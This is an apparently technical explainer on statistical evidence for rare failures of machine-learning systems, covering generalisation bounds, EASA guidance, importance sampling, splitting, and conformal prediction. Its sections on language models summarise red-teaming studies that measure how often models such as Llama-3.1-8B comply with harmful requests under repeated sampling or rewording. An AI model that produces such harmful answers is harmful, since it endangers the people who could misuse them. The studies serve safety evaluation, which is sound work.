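A network with a large share gets a small margin, so the team wants to give large shares to the networks that training is likely to find. One way is to favour networks with short descriptions. The team fixes a compression format in advance and gives a network that takes K bits a share of 2^(−K), which makes ln(1/P(h)) about 0.69 K. For a network with a million weights, trained on a million examples, the margin is 333 points at the full 32 million bits and 8.3 points if the team can compress the network to 20,000 bits. But the guarantee covers only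 the compressed network, and compression on that scale may well add errors.

PAC-Bayes bounds take a different route ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Here the team ends up with a probability distribution Q over networks and draws a fresh network from Q for each prediction. P is again a distribution that it fixed before seeing the data. With D for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P, the margin on the average error is

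√((D + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose P spreads a weight evenly over some range. If the network works only when that weight lies within a particular tenth of the range, the weight adds ln 10, or 2.3, to D. If the weight hardly matters, Q can also spread it evenly over the whole range, and the weight adds nothing to D. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a small margin if most of them tolerate large changes.

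P resembles a Bayesian prior, but the bound holds even if P doesn't reflect anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen P gives a loose bound, whereas a badly chosen prior in the earlier Bayesian calculations could give false confidence. Many teams tighten the bound by training P on part of their data and computing the margin on the remainder. The remainder then serves much the same purpose as a test set. The guarantee applies to the randomised predictor, so a team that wants to deploy one fixed network needs a further argument.

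### Bounds for language models

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, because that probability can be close to zero, but bounds of the Hoeffding kind need a limited range. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by smoothing the predictions: a small part of the probability is always spread evenly over the vocabulary, so no token's probability can fall to zero and the loss has an upper limit.

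The first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, which covered models with up to nearly a billion parameters, also required extreme compression. They came from SubLoRA, a method that describes a trained model with far fewer numbers than it has weights. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, the reverse of what counting weights would suggest.

Those bounds became vacuous again for models with billions of parameters, and the compressed models wrote poor text. The tightness of the bounds also depended on the number of documents in the training set, because tokens within a document are not independent. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) counted tokens instead by comparing the loss on each token with its expected value given the text before it. The running total of these differences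 is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and it rarely drifts far from zero even though the tokens are not independent. Having many more data points let them compress the models less and still obtain non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

"Non-vacuous" is a weak standard that usually means only that the bound is better than random guessing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a guarantee equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 1 in 20,000 would qualify. The martingale argument also concerns the next token after text that occurs in the training data, which is a narrower claim than one about new documents. The loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, while a safety engineer is more interested in what the model writes.

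These results help settle whether large models learn regularities or merely repeat their training text. They are much less useful for estimating how often a deployed system will fail.

### A plain test set is usually tighter

Suppose a team has 100,000 labelled images. If it holds back 10,000 for testing and the trained network gets them all right, the upper bound on the error is 0.03% at 95% confidence. If it instead trains on all 100,000 with no training errors, then compresses the network to 20,000 bits without losing accuracy, the compression bound is about 13%. To match the test-set bound, the team would have to describe the network in fewer than 39 bits, which is less than five letters of ordinary text. Even if the network got 100 of the 10,000 test images wrong, the Clopper-Pearson bound would be only about 1.2%.

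Both methods assume that examples are drawn independently from the operational profile, which is easier to arrange for a small test set than for training data. The test-set bound also requires that nobody used the test data to train or choose the network. The learning-theory bound permits any amount of training and selection on the examples used to compute it, provided the team fixed the family of models, or the distribution P, beforehand.

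Learning-theory bounds need no held-out test set, which can help when data are scarce. If a team with 300 labelled cases holds back 60 for testing and sees no errors, it gets an upper bound of 4.9% on the error rate. If it instead chooses among 1,024 simple rules and finds one that fits all 300 cases, the learning-theory bound is 3.3%. When the alternative is to test on a fifth of the data, and neither approach finds an error, the learning-theory bound is tighter for families of up to about 160,000 models. This limit allows for short checklists and small decision trees, but no useful neural network.

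Learning theory can also help when no clean test set exists. A language model trained on much of the public internet may have seen the test questions, which invalidates a test-set bound but not a bound designed for training data. A team can also calculate the margin before collecting data, to see whether a simpler family of models would need fewer examples. For a large network with a sound test set, though, it's hard to see what the learning-theory bound adds to the safety argument.

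### What European aviation guidance asks for

In aviation, the regulator EASA has explicitly asked for such bounds. Its concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Objective LM-04 reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under objective LM-14, the applicant should then verify them using the test data.

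Drawing on a 2020 report it wrote with the company Daedalean, EASA concedes that the bounds for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It doesn't rule out sharper bounds in future. In the meantime, it lets applicants use bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on model complexity, but these require a large test set in addition to the training set.

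For most neural networks, an applicant can meet LM-04 with an ordinary held-out bound. LM-14 then adds little, because test data can show that a bound derived from the training data was wrong but can't independently check a bound computed from the test data themselves. For an independent check, the applicant would have to split the test data and use one part for each objective.

The surrounding objectives are probably more useful in practice. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no data point with the training and validation sets, and it should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data where appropriate. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if they change the data or the training because of poor test results. Applicants should examine how much the trained model changes when they replace some training examples, introduce labelling errors or start from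 different random weights. They must confirm that the system does not keep learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do. EASA lets applicants set the acceptable levels for most performance measures, depending on the use.

Issue 02 is guidance and has no legal force of its own. It can still affect a particular project, because by 2023 EASA was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, according to its AI Roadmap 2.0 of that year. In June 2026 the agency opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

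The formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In a September briefing for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they verify that a model generalises, but did not mention bounds.

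### From average error to rare, severe failures

Even a tight generalisation bound limits only the average error across all inputs and all kinds of mistake. A 2% bound on a pedestrian detector's error could hold whether most of its errors were harmless confusions between cyclists and pedestrians or all of them were missed children.

A team can weight the loss by severity. But if a missed pedestrian counts 1,000 times as much as a harmless confusion, the loss ranges from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1, and Hoeffding's margin becomes 1,000 times as large. The team can instead count only severe failures. The network may then have none in training, but the complexity term stays the same however rare they are. For a braking network of 20,000 bits, showing that the probability of a severe failure is below 1 in 1,000 would take nearly 14 million failure-free training encounters, compared with 2,995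 failure-free held-out tests.

Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare events. Reducing its margin to 1 in 10,000 for a single fixed model takes about 150 million examples, 5,000 times as many as the zero-failure formula requires for a claim of that size.

The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is harder still to demonstrate, since even with no complexity term it takes three billion hours without a failure. EASA wants applicants to use the measured performance in the safety assessment of the whole system, where other components may catch a wrong output before it does harm. It does not expect a generalisation bound to show that the target is met.

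## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Supporting a claim about very rare failures takes an enormous number of examples, whether a team relies on held-out tests or a generalisation bound. A simulator can supply them cheaply, and the practitioners surveyed in 2017 preferred simulated test cases to probabilistic methods. But a claim based on simulated tests is also statistical, and if failures are rare enough, almost every random run will finish without one.

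Suppose the braking system fails in one simulated encounter in a million. If a team draws n encounters from the operational profile and counts the failures, the standard error of its estimate, as a share of the true probability p, is

√((1 − p) / (n · p)).

Estimating a failure rate of about one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million simulated runs, which would produce about 100 failures. At four seconds per run, one simulator would take nearly 13 years.

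### Importance sampling

The team can save most of these runs by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it. If it draws encounters from a distribution Q instead of the operational profile P, the formula for the failure probability becomes

p = Σ P(x) · F(x) = Σ Q(x) · w(x) · F(x), with w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

where F(x) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of w(x) · F(x) over the simulated encounters. An encounter that is 1,000 times as common in the tests as in real use therefore counts for a thousandth.

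Suppose the system fails only when a child steps out from behind a parked van, which happens in one encounter in 100,000, and that it then fails one time in ten. The team makes half of its 2,000 simulated encounters of this kind, each with a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. It should see about 100 failures, which gives

100 × 0.00002 / 2,000 = 1 in a million,

with a standard error of about 10%. These 2,000 runs do the work of 100 million.

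The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the network also misses everyone holding an open umbrella, which accounts for another one in 100,000 encounters. The true failure probability is then 11 in a million. The 1,000 ordinary encounters in the team's sample have only a 1% chance of including an umbrella. In the other 99% of cases, the team still reports one in a million with a 10% error, although the true probability is 11 times higher. If an umbrella does turn up, that single failure has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. The method is unbiased because its estimates average out to the true probability, but hardly any single campaign comes close to it.

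If Q leaves out umbrellas altogether, even the average is wrong. The ideal Q would produce only failures, in their true proportions, but the team would already have to know every failure to build it. Training a model to recognise dangerous cases has the same problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, for language models, ordinary sampling yields only one example of the event per 1/p runs, so there is little to learn from.

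### Multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. The team then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 encounters from the operational profile and rank them by score.
2. Set a threshold that the worst 10% reach, and discard the other 900.
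3. Copy survivors at random until there are 1,000 encounters again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, for example to the pedestrian's speed or angle. Reject any change that takes the encounter back across the threshold, and accept the others at rates that preserve the proportions of the operational profile.
5. Repeat from the ranking step with a stricter threshold each time, until the threshold is a collision.

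The failure probability is the product of the shares that passed each threshold:

p = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(level K | level K − 1).

Six levels of 0.1 give one in a million. With N samples per level and a share r passing each time, the relative error under ideal conditions is about

√(K · (1 − r) / (N · r)) = √(6 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1)) = 23%.

That takes 6,000 runs, compared with about 18.5 million for plain simulation at the same precision. "Ideal" means that the samples at each level are independent. But copies start out identical, and each change in step 4 needs its own run. With 100 changes per copy, the total is about half a million runs.

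Splitting can also miss the umbrellas, because the first 1,000 encounters probably include none and small changes to speed and angle never add one. The score doesn't help either, because the same encounter without the umbrella may be nowhere near a collision. Repeating the whole calculation will usually give about the same wrong answer, so agreement between repetitions is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

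As a safeguard with either method, the team should also run plain random tests. The umbrella problem has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 300,000 of them. If those tests reveal no failure outside the regions the team already knows, it can conclude with 95% confidence that all other failures together have a probability below one in 100,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million tests.

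### When few perturbed inputs fail

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues introduced it to the assessment of neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Until then, verifiers had mostly checked whether any input in a given region makes the network violate a requirement. Webb and colleagues instead estimated the share of the region that does so, for instance the share of slight changes to an image that alter its classification.

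Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. It has only six inputs, so formal methods can determine which requirements it can violate. The network could violate 172 of the 500 requirements tested. With 10,000 samples per level, a pass share of 0.1 and 1,000 changes per copy, splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest violations, even with ten billion samples. It also took about three minutes per requirement, while a typical splitting run took three seconds.

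If no violation exists, splitting would go on forever, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen limit and report zero. A positive result proves that a violation exists, because the method has found one, but a zero is only statistical evidence that violations are extremely rare or absent.

Showing that few perturbed inputs fail is much weaker in practice than showing that none do. If each pixel in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are about 10³⁷⁴ versions of the image. If one in a billion fails, about 10³⁶⁵ versions fail. Random camera noise will hardly ever produce one of these, but an attacker needs only one and can search for it. Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be unsuitable where there is an effective adversary.

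For failures that arise by chance, the share is usually more informative than a yes-or-no answer. Dong and colleagues argue that a large network will very rarely be safe against every perturbation of every input, and that real applications tolerate some risk. The yes-or-no answer would therefore be "no" for almost any network, however good. Their cell-based method uses such shares as its local failure rates.

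The answer also depends on which perturbations the team considers. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during training meant to protect it against pixel changes of up to 10% of the brightness range. The classifier became more robust to changes of up to 20%, but its robustness to changes of up to 30% began to decline after about 20 rounds.

### Rare outputs of language models

Splitting needs small changes, which have no obvious equivalent in text because replacing a single word can change the whole meaning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore applied splitting to the numbers inside the model, just before it chooses a token. They estimated how often random inputs would make a particular token the model's first choice, in cases where that probability was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

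Importance sampling over input texts often found no example of the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. A quicker method that treats parts of the internal state as independent tended to overestimate the probabilities. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from one token to another. Parulekar and Liu traced some serious underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the internal states. The sampler may also reach states that no actual text would produce.

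Even the reference values were uncertain, because they came from 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in that many inputs, so the relative standard error is 48%. The models had only one to four layers, and their inputs were strings of unrelated tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a diagnostic, not as a way to certify safety.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study how a model's answers to the same question vary. They put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

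To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activations to make such answers more common, sample from this altered model and reweight the answers. An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios between the original and altered models, so it can easily become very large. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 200 tokens multiplies to about 190 million. The researchers limit this by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. They can also mix the two models, so that any answer the original could give remains possible.

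The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer, which rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ for one request to the model Phi-4. The lower figure is hard to verify, because 10,000 plain samples without a harmful answer only show that the probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

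With probabilities this small, a tiny absolute error can be many times the estimate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends judging an estimate by the width of its confidence interval relative to its value.

### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to test self-driving software in simulated traffic. At each time step, the program identifies the surrounding vehicle that poses the greatest danger. It multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre that vehicle might make by the probability that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It then makes the dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves all other vehicles to drive normally. To weight a run, the program divides the normal probability of the manoeuvre made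 at each time step by its adjusted probability, then multiplies these ratios together.

The program has no access to the internals of the software under test, so it estimates the crash probabilities with a model of a human driver. This works well if the software has trouble in the same situations as people. If a person would handle a manoeuvre easily but the software would not, that manoeuvre stays as rare in the tests as in ordinary traffic, and the tests may miss it.

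*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 simulated miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million. The tests also exposed unexpected stops at some roundabouts, which Autoware's developers then fixed. But a system that crashes every 332 miles hardly needs accelerated testing, since ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The method would be far more useful for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver, which would take about 33 million miles to crash 100 times.

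Liu and colleagues separately tested the software in deliberately difficult scenarios, where it passed 6 of 14 driving skills. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the scenarios where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. As with SMIRK's grid of tests, this percentage is not a measure of how often the software would fail in use.

### From the simulator to the road

All these methods reduce sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of runs. Differences between the simulator and the world also cause error, which more runs don't reduce. According to *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used in these driving tests, crash rates are accurate only if the simulated traffic is representative. Simulated road users may not behave like people, vehicles may move unrealistically, and situations may occur in the wrong proportions. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario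 Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports all three biases in existing simulations of dangerous traffic.

One way to check a simulator is to compare its output with real statistics. Simulated human drivers in Liu and colleagues' tests crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The mix of crash types also resembled the mix in Ann Arbor, where the test site is. However, the researchers had made each simulated driver occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and had adjusted how often this happened until the crash types matched real data. A close match to the same kind of data is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction for another town would be. They had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

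Matching human crashes also leaves open whether a neural network would react to a simulated pedestrian as it does to a real one. To examine this, a team can stage the same encounters on a test track and in the simulator. The failure probabilities are related by

p(road) ≤ p(simulator) + P(fails on the road but passes in the simulator).

Suppose the team stages 300 encounters on the track, drawn from the operational profile, and the car never fails one that it passed in the simulator. At 95% confidence, the probability of passing in the simulator but failing on the track is then below 1%. Even if the simulator gives a failure rate of one in a million, the bound for the road is just over 1%. If the car passed all 300 track tests, those tests alone would support a 1% bound.

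To make more use of the simulator, the team needs to argue for a limit on the simulator's error. It might claim, for instance, that the real failure rate is at most twice the simulated rate under all conditions. The team can test this claim where failures are common. If the simulator predicts failures in 10% of encounters in heavy rain, and the car fails in 20 of 200 track tests, the real rate is at most 14% at 95% confidence, or 1.4 times the prediction. Where the simulator predicts one failure in a million, the team cannot observe enough failures to check the claim, so it has to use engineering judgement to decide whether the same limit applies.

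Published work has not gone that far. Liu and colleagues drove a Tesla and a car running Autoware on their test track, but only to show that the tests are feasible with real vehicles. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated tests typically depend on validated simulation models, and cite a call for a stronger statistical basis for claims about how closely simulations match reality.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

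Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test to those in a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for language models. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a query that has never produced a bad answer may still have a one in 10,000 chance of doing so.

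They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p does. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, under which the share S of queries above a high score ψ satisfies

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries.

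Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, because most queries are of little help in predicting the worst ones.

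The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these misses involved probabilities so small that they hardly mattered in absolute terms, but such probabilities can matter in a deployment with billions of queries.

To save computing time, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence in most of these experiments. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete answers and looked for a key word. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5, and their forecasts of whether the worst query would exceed a probability of one half were right 75% of the time.

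They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The probability of at least one failure can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. With 100,000 queries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%. Forecasts for up to 500,000 queries, tested by drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 available, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

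Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use means extrapolating over six. The line is fitted to only the ten highest scores, so a few unusual queries can change its slope, and the forecasts come without uncertainty estimates. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the scores follow a straight line. If one query in a million uses a trick that is absent from the test, the ten highest scores may not reveal it. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, but attackers change their questions once they learn what works.

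Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to make a similar forecast for 7,725 reworded requests and found good agreement. But they used 30% of the requests to predict the other 70%, a set little more than twice as large, and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both sets.

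## Uncertainty estimates for individual outputs

A failure rate is an average over all the situations in which people use a system, so it can be badly wrong for any one of them. The detector that misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians by day and 1 in 100 at night fails about once in 900 encounters if a tenth of them happen at night. That average rate is eleven times too high by day and nine times too low at night. An estimate for each image would be more useful, because the car could slow down for the doubtful ones and drive normally otherwise. For this reason, *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) objects to the common practice of attaching a model's average error to each of its predictions.

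The failure probability of a single output describes a group of outputs. If an output has an estimated failure probability of 2%, about 2% of all outputs with that estimate should be wrong. Methods differ in how they form the groups and how much evidence they need about each.

### Why a network's score is not a probability

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number z for each label. The softmax function then turns these numbers into scores that are positive and add up to 1:

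score of label i = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).

The formula does not tie the scores to how often the network is right, even though they look like probabilities. Suppose the raw numbers are 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian", which gives "pedestrian" a score of 88%. If an engineer doubles all the raw numbers, that score rises to 98%, but the network still picks the same label for every image, so it makes the same mistakes.

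Softmax scores also have to add up to 1 when none of the labels fits. In an example from Fakour and colleagues, a network trained on cats and dogs gives a picture of a cactus a score of 85% for one of the two labels. A photo that clearly shows both a cat and a dog may get 50% for each, which looks like doubt even though both labels fit. Retraining the same network from different random weights can also change the scores. Still, Fakour and colleagues cite a study that used the softmax scores of deep networks to identify unfamiliar images. This worked reasonably well, though not for images that someone had altered to deceive the network.

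### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match the share of correct outputs:

P(correct | score = s) = s.

The usual measure of how far a network falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the outputs into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct outputs, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs have an average score of 95% and 93% of them are correct, while the other 200 have an average score of 70% and 60% are correct. The ECE is

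0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 percentage points.

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by a constant fitted on held-out data. Like the doubling above, it changes the scores but not the chosen labels.

Scores can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. A detector that is right 90% of the time and gives every image a score of 90% has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't show which images are doubtful. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, penalises such uninformative scores. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that the ECE depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets.

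The ECE is also far too coarse for safety claims. An ECE of one percentage point is a good result, but it is 100 times a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a team would need about 30,000 outputs scored at 99.99%, with no errors, to show with 95% confidence that such outputs fail at most 1 time in 10,000.

### Calibration when conditions change

Early studies found that networks' confidence scores were too high, and that distribution shift made this worse. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got worse under shift even when networks kept some of their accuracy.

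*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six image classifiers and found that newer networks behave differently, giving scores that are too low on ordinary images. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6. The paper also tested the classifiers on images damaged with 19 effects, such as fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, the newer networks' accuracy fell by more than their scores did. Because those scores had started too low, their ECE improved.

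Temperature scaling removes that safety margin. For another new network, EVA, it raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-worst level of damage and by 3.4 points at the worst. A correction fitted in good conditions can therefore make the scores less reliable when conditions worsen. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on photographs of skin lesions, calibration again worsened along with accuracy. They suspect that the robustness seen earlier came from training on huge numbers of similar images.

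Roschewitz and colleagues tested 420 classifiers across eight tasks under real shifts in the data, such as new hospital scanners and new regions. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model gave better calibration than training from scratch, and averaging three networks also helped. For single networks, the most effective step was adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift but often made it worse in familiar conditions. A team would have to decide which conditions matter more, and it can't check calibration under a particular shift without labelled images from that shift.

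### What ensembles and Bayesian networks add

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over the weights θ and averages its predictions over that distribution:

P(y | x, data) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) · P(θ | data) dθ.

Engineers approximate the uncertainty in a large network's output because nobody can compute it exactly. One method, the deep ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their outputs. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, takes less computation. It runs one network several times with different neurons switched off.

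An ensemble is useful because disagreement among its networks helps distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that a single network's score can't separate. Suppose five networks each give a blurred figure a 50% score for "pedestrian", while for another image their scores are 99%, 98%, 50%, 2% and 1%. The average is 50% in both cases. The first image is probably ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data would not help. The second shows epistemic uncertainty, meaning that the training data don't determine the answer and more examples could settle it.

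Agreement among the five networks is weaker evidence, because they all learned from the same images. If none of those images shows a person under an open umbrella, all five may give such a person a high score for "no pedestrian". *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) warns that Bayesian predictors rely on "many unverifiable and/or incorrect assumptions".

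In *DADEE*, Ataei and Dhiman (2024) compared several of these methods on a small artificial problem, inside and outside the range of the training data. They concluded that ensembles give good uncertainty estimates outside that range, and that networks trained to predict errors directly give good estimates inside it.

| Method | Calibration error inside the range | Calibration error outside the range |
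|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Network trained to predict errors | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Anchored ensemble and error prediction combined | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The figures support the claim about ensembles only for the anchored kind, in which training ties each network to its own random draw from the prior, and even these are only slightly better than direct error prediction. Combining an ensemble with direct error prediction worked much better than using either alone, and it gave the safest controller in a robot simulation. A robot may hit an obstacle if it underestimates its uncertainty, and will not enter tight spaces if it overestimates it.

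### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction accepts the network's scores, however poor, and uses held-out cases to work out how much allowance to make for them. Its output is a set of labels instead of a single one. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. To obtain sets that contain the true label at least 99% of the time, a team can proceed as follows:

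1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, subtract the network's score for the true label from 1. A high result means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the 999 results and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every label for which 1 minus the score is no higher than the threshold.

With n held-out cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the rank in step 3 is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 1,000 × 0.99, or 990.

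Suppose the threshold is 0.97, so every label with a score of at least 3% goes into the set. A new image scores 90% for "pedestrian", 8% for "cyclist" and 2% for "neither". The set is then "pedestrian or cyclist", and the car should brake for either.

The proof uses only the rank of the new image's result, which nobody knows yet, when it is added to the other 999. If all orderings of the 1,000 images are equally likely, the new result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set misses the true label only if the new result is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000, or less if there are ties. This bound holds however accurate the network is, though a poor network produces large, unhelpful sets.

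Exchangeability means that all orderings are equally likely. It is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), but it still fails if the held-out images come from daytime driving and the new one from a night drive, or if the 999 images come from ten video clips and the new one from an eleventh. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), a robot predicts regions that should contain a pedestrian's next position 90% of the time. In unfamiliar conditions, the regions could temporarily contain it less often. The researchers also trimmed the regions to help the robot navigate, which would void the guarantee even in familiar conditions.

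### What the average hides

The 99% is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a team has only one. According to a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, about one calibration set in 20 would leave the system with a true miss rate above 1.6%. The team can guard against this with a higher threshold. If it uses the 995th smallest result instead of the 990th, it can be at least 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than 1%.

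*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses this stricter kind of guarantee because the calibration data stay the same while the car is driving. It adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to the required coverage. With 999 calibration cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, which would raise a 99% requirement to an impossible 102.9%. A 99% guarantee at that confidence requires nearly 15,000 cases.

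The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of input. Suppose the sets contain the truth 95% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time for children at dusk, who make up 5% of cases. Coverage for everyone else is then 96.8%, and

0.95 × 96.8% + 0.05 × 60% = 95%.

The guarantee holds even though the system misses two in five of these children. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input. A team can calibrate each group separately if it has thought of the group and has enough cases from it. Only about 50 of the 999 calibration cases would be children at dusk, too few for a separate 99% threshold, which requires at least 99.

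The number of cases needed rises quickly as the allowed miss rate α falls. The rank (n + 1)(1 − α) must not exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 9,999 cases. With one fewer, no finite threshold meets the requirement, and the set has to contain every label. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts where moving objects could be, handles an infinite threshold by treating the whole plane as possibly occupied, which would leave a robot no free space to move into.

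Even with 9,999 calibration cases, the miss rate meets the target only on average. The threshold is then the largest result in the calibration set, and there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, a team needs 29,956 cases, the same number as in the zero-failure test. Conformal prediction gives the car more useful outputs, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed to support a claim about rare failures.

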